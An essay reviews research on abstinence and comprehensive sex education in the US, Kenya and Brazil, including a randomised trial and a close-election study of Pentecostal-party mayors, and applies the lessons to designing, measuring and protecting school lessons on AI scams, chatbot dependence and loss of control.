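The federal government is not allowed to dictate the curriculum, but it can pay for lessons and attach conditions. Congress did so in the welfare reform law of 1996. From 1998, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) offered states $50 million a year for abstinence education. States had to add $3 for every $4 of federal money, so the annual total could reach $87.5 million.

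HHS's *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs* lists the eight conditions attached to the funding. A programme's "exclusive purpose" had to be teaching the benefits of abstaining from sex, which left little room for recommending condoms. It also had to teach that sex outside marriage is likely to cause psychological and physical harm, and that faithful marriage is the expected standard.

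States that took the money decided which programmes to fund. Within two years they had funded more than 700, including some run by school boards, health departments, universities and religious groups. Congress influenced many lessons while spending less than $2 a year for each of the roughly 46 million pupils then in the country's public schools.

The money may also have changed state laws. Carr and Packham (2016), in *The Effects of State-Mandated Abstinence-Based Sex Education on Teen Health Outcomes*, argue that it gave states a reason to require schools to stress abstinence, and six states adopted such mandates after the programme began. In 1997, a North Carolina school board ordered chapters on contraception and sexually transmitted diseases removed from ninth-grade textbooks to comply with such a law.

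Congress could likewise set conditions on grants for AI safety lessons. It could require schools to cover loss of control, or define safety so narrowly that the grants covered only lessons on passwords and scams.

### Four abstinence programmes and a lottery

Congress also authorised a scientific test of the abstinence programmes. Trenholm, Devaney and colleagues (2007), in the full report of the same title, describe a randomised trial of four of them. One was in Powhatan, a mostly white county in Virginia, and the others served poorer communities in Miami, Milwaukee and the area around Clarksdale, Mississippi. Each offered more than 50 hours of lessons, a lot for programmes with this funding. Fifth graders near Clarksdale had a weekly class for two years.

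A lottery decided which of 2,501 young people could take part. Four to six years later, when they were about sixteen and a half on average, 2,057 of them answered a survey:

| Survey answer | Offered the programme | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Had never had sex | 49% | 49% |
| Had not had sex in the past year | 56% | 55% |
| Had sex in the past year, sometimes with a condom | 17% | 17% |
| Had sex in the past year, never with a condom | 4% | 4% |
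| Average share of 13 diseases classified correctly | 69% | 67% |
| Said birth control pills never prevent HIV (true) | 73% | 69% |
| Said condoms never prevent HIV (false) | 21% | 17% |
| Said condoms never prevent herpes or HPV (false) | 23% | 15% |

The first four rows are about behaviour, and the programmes had no detectable effect on any of them. Supporters had hoped that fewer pupils would have sex, and critics had feared that more would have unprotected sex, but neither happened. Among pupils who had had sex, the average age at first sex was 14.9 in both groups.

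The programmes did make pupils slightly better at recognising which diseases spread through sex, but they also led more pupils to believe that condoms are useless against infection. Even this false belief didn't noticeably change how often pupils used condoms.

The programmes had looked more promising after one year, when the pupils were about 12 and more supportive of abstinence than the control group. Nearly all the pupils had friends who supported abstinence at the start, but four years later the typical pupil said that only two of their five closest friends still did.

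The trial has some weaknesses. It was likely to detect an overall effect only if the effect was about four percentage points or larger. Many pupils who were offered a place never used it, including 35 percent in Miami and up to 43 percent in Milwaukee. Schools in both cities already taught the control group about contraception, so the trial there compared abstinence programmes with ordinary lessons. It also relied entirely on teenagers' own answers about sex.

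### Whether broader lessons do better

Comprehensive sex education has a somewhat better record. Carr and Packham cite reviews that generally found that sex education doesn't lead teenagers to start having sex earlier or to have more partners.

Many of the studies that Carr and Packham cite found no significant link between either kind of programme and whether teenagers had sex. Comprehensive programmes were associated with less risky sexual behaviour, but that doesn't prove that the lessons caused the difference.

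Some sex education courses change behaviour. *Shared Components of Worldwide Successful Sexuality Education Interventions for Adolescents*, a systematic review of randomised trials, describes two, Reducing the Risk and Love Notes, whose pupils had fewer sexual partners and used more birth control. For another, Health Teacher, it lists gains in knowledge but none in behaviour. The review covers only programmes judged successful, so it can't show how often such programmes fail.

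Abstinence programmes also sometimes work. *Interventions to prevent unintended pregnancies among adolescents*, an overview of earlier reviews, found that these programmes improved four of five outcomes, including pregnancy and age at first sex, in three randomised trials. Predicting a course's results from its label is therefore risky.

Carr and Packham compared five states that began between 2002 and 2007 to require schools to stress abstinence with 21 states that kept comprehensive policies. The mandates had no detectable effect on teenage births or abortions. The 95 percent range for births ran from a fall of 3.7 percent to a rise of 6.1 percent, which rules out a large effect in either direction. Recorded infections rose by about 10 percent in Maine and Colorado, but this result weakened when Carr and Packham gave more weight to the more populous state.

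The comparison is less stark than it sounds, because three of the five states required schools to cover contraception as well as emphasise abstinence. Whether schools have to teach sex education at all may matter more. *The Effect of School-Based Sex Education on Teenage Sexual Behaviors and Health* (Bass, 2017), a conference abstract, estimates that a typical state mandate for sex education increased teenagers' condom use by 3 percent and reduced chlamydia by 8 percent.

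### Uniforms and facts about risk in Kenya

In a trial in western Kenya, Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2015, *Education, HIV, and Early Fertility*) followed about 19,000 pupils from 328 schools for seven years and tested their blood for infections, so they did not have to rely on teenagers' own accounts. In some schools, teachers were trained in the government's HIV curriculum, which stressed abstinence until marriage. Other schools gave pupils free uniforms, some did both, and some did neither.

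The HIV lessons alone reduced neither pregnancy nor infection. In some schools the researchers added a discussion of condoms. The only basis they could find for it in the official materials was a suggested class debate on whether schools should discuss condoms. Pupils in those schools learned more about condoms but didn't report using them more. Because the curriculum stressed abstinence, the study didn't test comprehensive sex education.

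The free uniforms, which cost about $6 each, did more to prevent pregnancy than the HIV lessons. After three years, 13 percent of girls in schools that gave out only uniforms had been pregnant, compared with 16 percent in the control schools, and fewer had dropped out. Pregnant girls usually had to leave school, so cheaper schooling gave girls a stronger reason to avoid pregnancy. Uniforms alone didn't reduce infections with a common herpes virus, but uniforms and HIV lessons together did. After seven years, 9.5 percent of girls in schools with both were infected, compared with 11.8 percent in the control schools.

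In an earlier trial in the same part of Kenya, a different kind of lesson did work on its own. Girls were told how common HIV was among men and boys of different ages, which showed them that older men were riskier partners. According to *Effectiveness of interventions to reduce child marriage and teen pregnancy*, childbearing fell by 32 percent over the following year, while training teachers in the standard curriculum had no effect. The lesson gave girls information they could use to choose between partners, which a general warning about sex doesn't provide.

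### When Brazilian mayors replaced principals

Most studies of sex education measure the effects of adding it to schools, but *Religious Mayors, School Appointments, and Teenage Pregnancy* (Mello and Garcia, 2026) covers places where schools dropped it.

Brazil's mayors control municipal schools and can appoint many of their principals. State governments run other schools in the same towns, and mayors have no authority over those. Sex education is optional in both kinds of school. Two political parties, the PRB and the PSC, have close ties to large churches in Pentecostalism, a fast-growing branch of Protestant Christianity. Both parties have argued that families should take charge of moral and sexual education, much as American opponents of sex education did in 1968 and 1969.

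Mello and Garcia used a regression discontinuity design, which here means comparing towns where the Pentecostal-party candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where the candidate narrowly lost. They used close elections because towns that elect Pentecostal-party mayors may differ from other towns in many ways, while towns on either side of a one-point margin are probably very similar. If births plotted against the margin of victory jump at zero, the mayor is the likely cause.

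The main estimate for births uses 430 contests from 2008, 2012 and 2016 with margins of up to 15 points, and gives the most weight to the closest ones. Mello and Garcia followed girls who were 9 or 10 at the election, shortly before they entered middle school, and counted births to them in the second to fifth years afterwards. The birth rate was about 3 per 1,000 girls higher where the Pentecostal-party candidate had won, a 40 percent increase on a rate of about 7.5.

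The changes in schools appeared only where the mayor had power:

| Change under a Pentecostal-party mayor | Municipal schools | State schools |
|---|---|---|
| Share offering sex education | −12.5 points | No clear change |
| Share of principals with under two years' experience | +21.7 points | No clear change |
| Girls dropping out at the end of middle school | +2.8 points | No clear change |

New mayors seem to have changed lessons by replacing principals. Politicians appoint about 40 percent of municipal principals, and principals have a lot of influence over optional topics. Mello and Garcia found no change in how towns divided their budgets or in which contraceptives their clinics stocked. The size of the local evangelical population made little difference to the effect on births. Close wins by other right-wing parties had no effect on births or sex education, even though that comparison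 included 2,872 elections.

Girls who were 16 or 17 at the election are a useful check because they had finished middle school. Their birth rate didn't clearly change, although the data can't rule out an increase of up to about 10 percent.

### How much of the rise sex education explains

The finding that births rose is fairly robust, since Mello and Garcia ran the analysis in 288 ways and found an increase every time. The evidence that schools taught less sex education is weaker. Without an adjustment for differences between Brazil's states, the fall was 6.3 points and not statistically significant. Principals also supplied the information on lessons, so a new principal might have described the same lessons differently.

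The two findings are also hard to reconcile. About 44 percent of pupils attend municipal schools, and only one in eight of those schools dropped sex education. If the missing lessons caused the whole increase, the paper's figures imply about 55 extra births for every 1,000 girls whose school dropped them, which is seven times the ordinary rate. An effect that large is very hard to believe when so many trials of sex education find no effect on behaviour.

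Other changes under the new mayors probably contributed. Drug prevention lessons fell by 20 points in municipal schools, although the paper's discussion wrongly describes them as unaffected. More girls dropped out, and the Kenyan trial suggests that keeping girls in school can itself prevent pregnancies. HPV vaccination, which Brazil carries out partly through schools, fell by 19 points among girls aged 9 to 11. Mello and Garcia accept that the lost lessons may be one sign of a broader change in the schools. They also couldn't link individual mothers to their schools.

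The paper is inconsistent about whether the 3 extra births are a yearly average or a total for the whole period. A yearly average is more likely, because the estimate for the fifth year alone is above 6. In an average town in the study, with 400 girls in the age group, that would be about one extra birth a year. The sample excludes Brazil's larger towns and cities, where about 60 percent of the population lives.

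The study is therefore strong evidence that these mayors affected girls' lives and weaker evidence on how much the sex education lessons mattered.

### Judging AI lessons by conduct or by judgement

Lessons on scams and chatbot dependence are meant to change what pupils do, and the Kenyan results suggest that they should be specific. Telling a class that AI scams are common is a bit like teaching the average risk of HIV. It's probably more useful to tell pupils that a caller can fake a relative's voice, so they should hang up and ring the relative's usual number. Schools can also change pupils' circumstances, as the free uniforms did. For example, a lunchtime club might help a lonely pupil more than a warning about AI companions would.

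Researchers can measure these results directly. A few months after a lesson on scams, a school could send pupils a harmless fake scam and count how many type in a password. For chatbot dependence, it could compare pupils' phone records of hours spent on companion apps, along with their sleep and time with friends. Parents would have to agree, but that needn't leave the study with too few pupils. In Powhatan and Clarksdale, more than 90 percent of parents gave signed consent for the abstinence trial, far more than opt-in surveys often get.

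The effect of a lesson on companion apps at age 11 may have worn off by 15, when a pupil's friends all use them, so schools should probably repeat the lesson.

Lessons on loss of control aim to improve pupils' civic judgement, for which there is no measure equivalent to the pregnancy rate. Unchanged behaviour wouldn't mean the lesson had failed, and counting how many pupils joined a campaign or signed a petition would measure political recruitment. Researchers could test whether pupils can still argue both sides a year or more later, and also ask them what new evidence would change their minds.

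The abstinence trial also offers a way to detect exaggerated fear. Its list of 13 diseases included four that don't spread through sex, so pupils couldn't do well by calling every disease sexually transmitted. A test on AI could mix real incidents with invented ones, which would show whether pupils had learned to tell them apart or had learned only to believe or scoff at every warning.

A school that teaches both kinds of lesson in one unit should report the results separately. Otherwise, legislators might cut a good lesson on loss of control because pupils still fell for scams, or keep a useless lesson on scams because pupils could define "deepfake".

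### How AI lessons could disappear without a vote

Loss of control is now at most an optional topic in most American schools, as sex education is in Brazil. American mayors rarely choose principals, but a new superintendent or principal who dislikes the topic could use its two lessons for something else, without a hearing that parents could attend or a change to the state standards that reporters could notice. When the Kansas board removed evolution, by contrast, everyone could read what it had cut, and voters could remove the members responsible.

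Naming the topic in state standards would make it harder to drop quietly, but somebody would still have to check whether schools taught it. Mello and Garcia could detect the loss of sex education only because Brazilian principals regularly reported in a national survey which optional topics their schools covered. Maryland's AI collaborative, which must report on AI instruction from December 2027, could ask about loss of control and other risks by name. It should ask teachers and pupils as well, because a principal who had dropped the lessons might be reluctant to say so.
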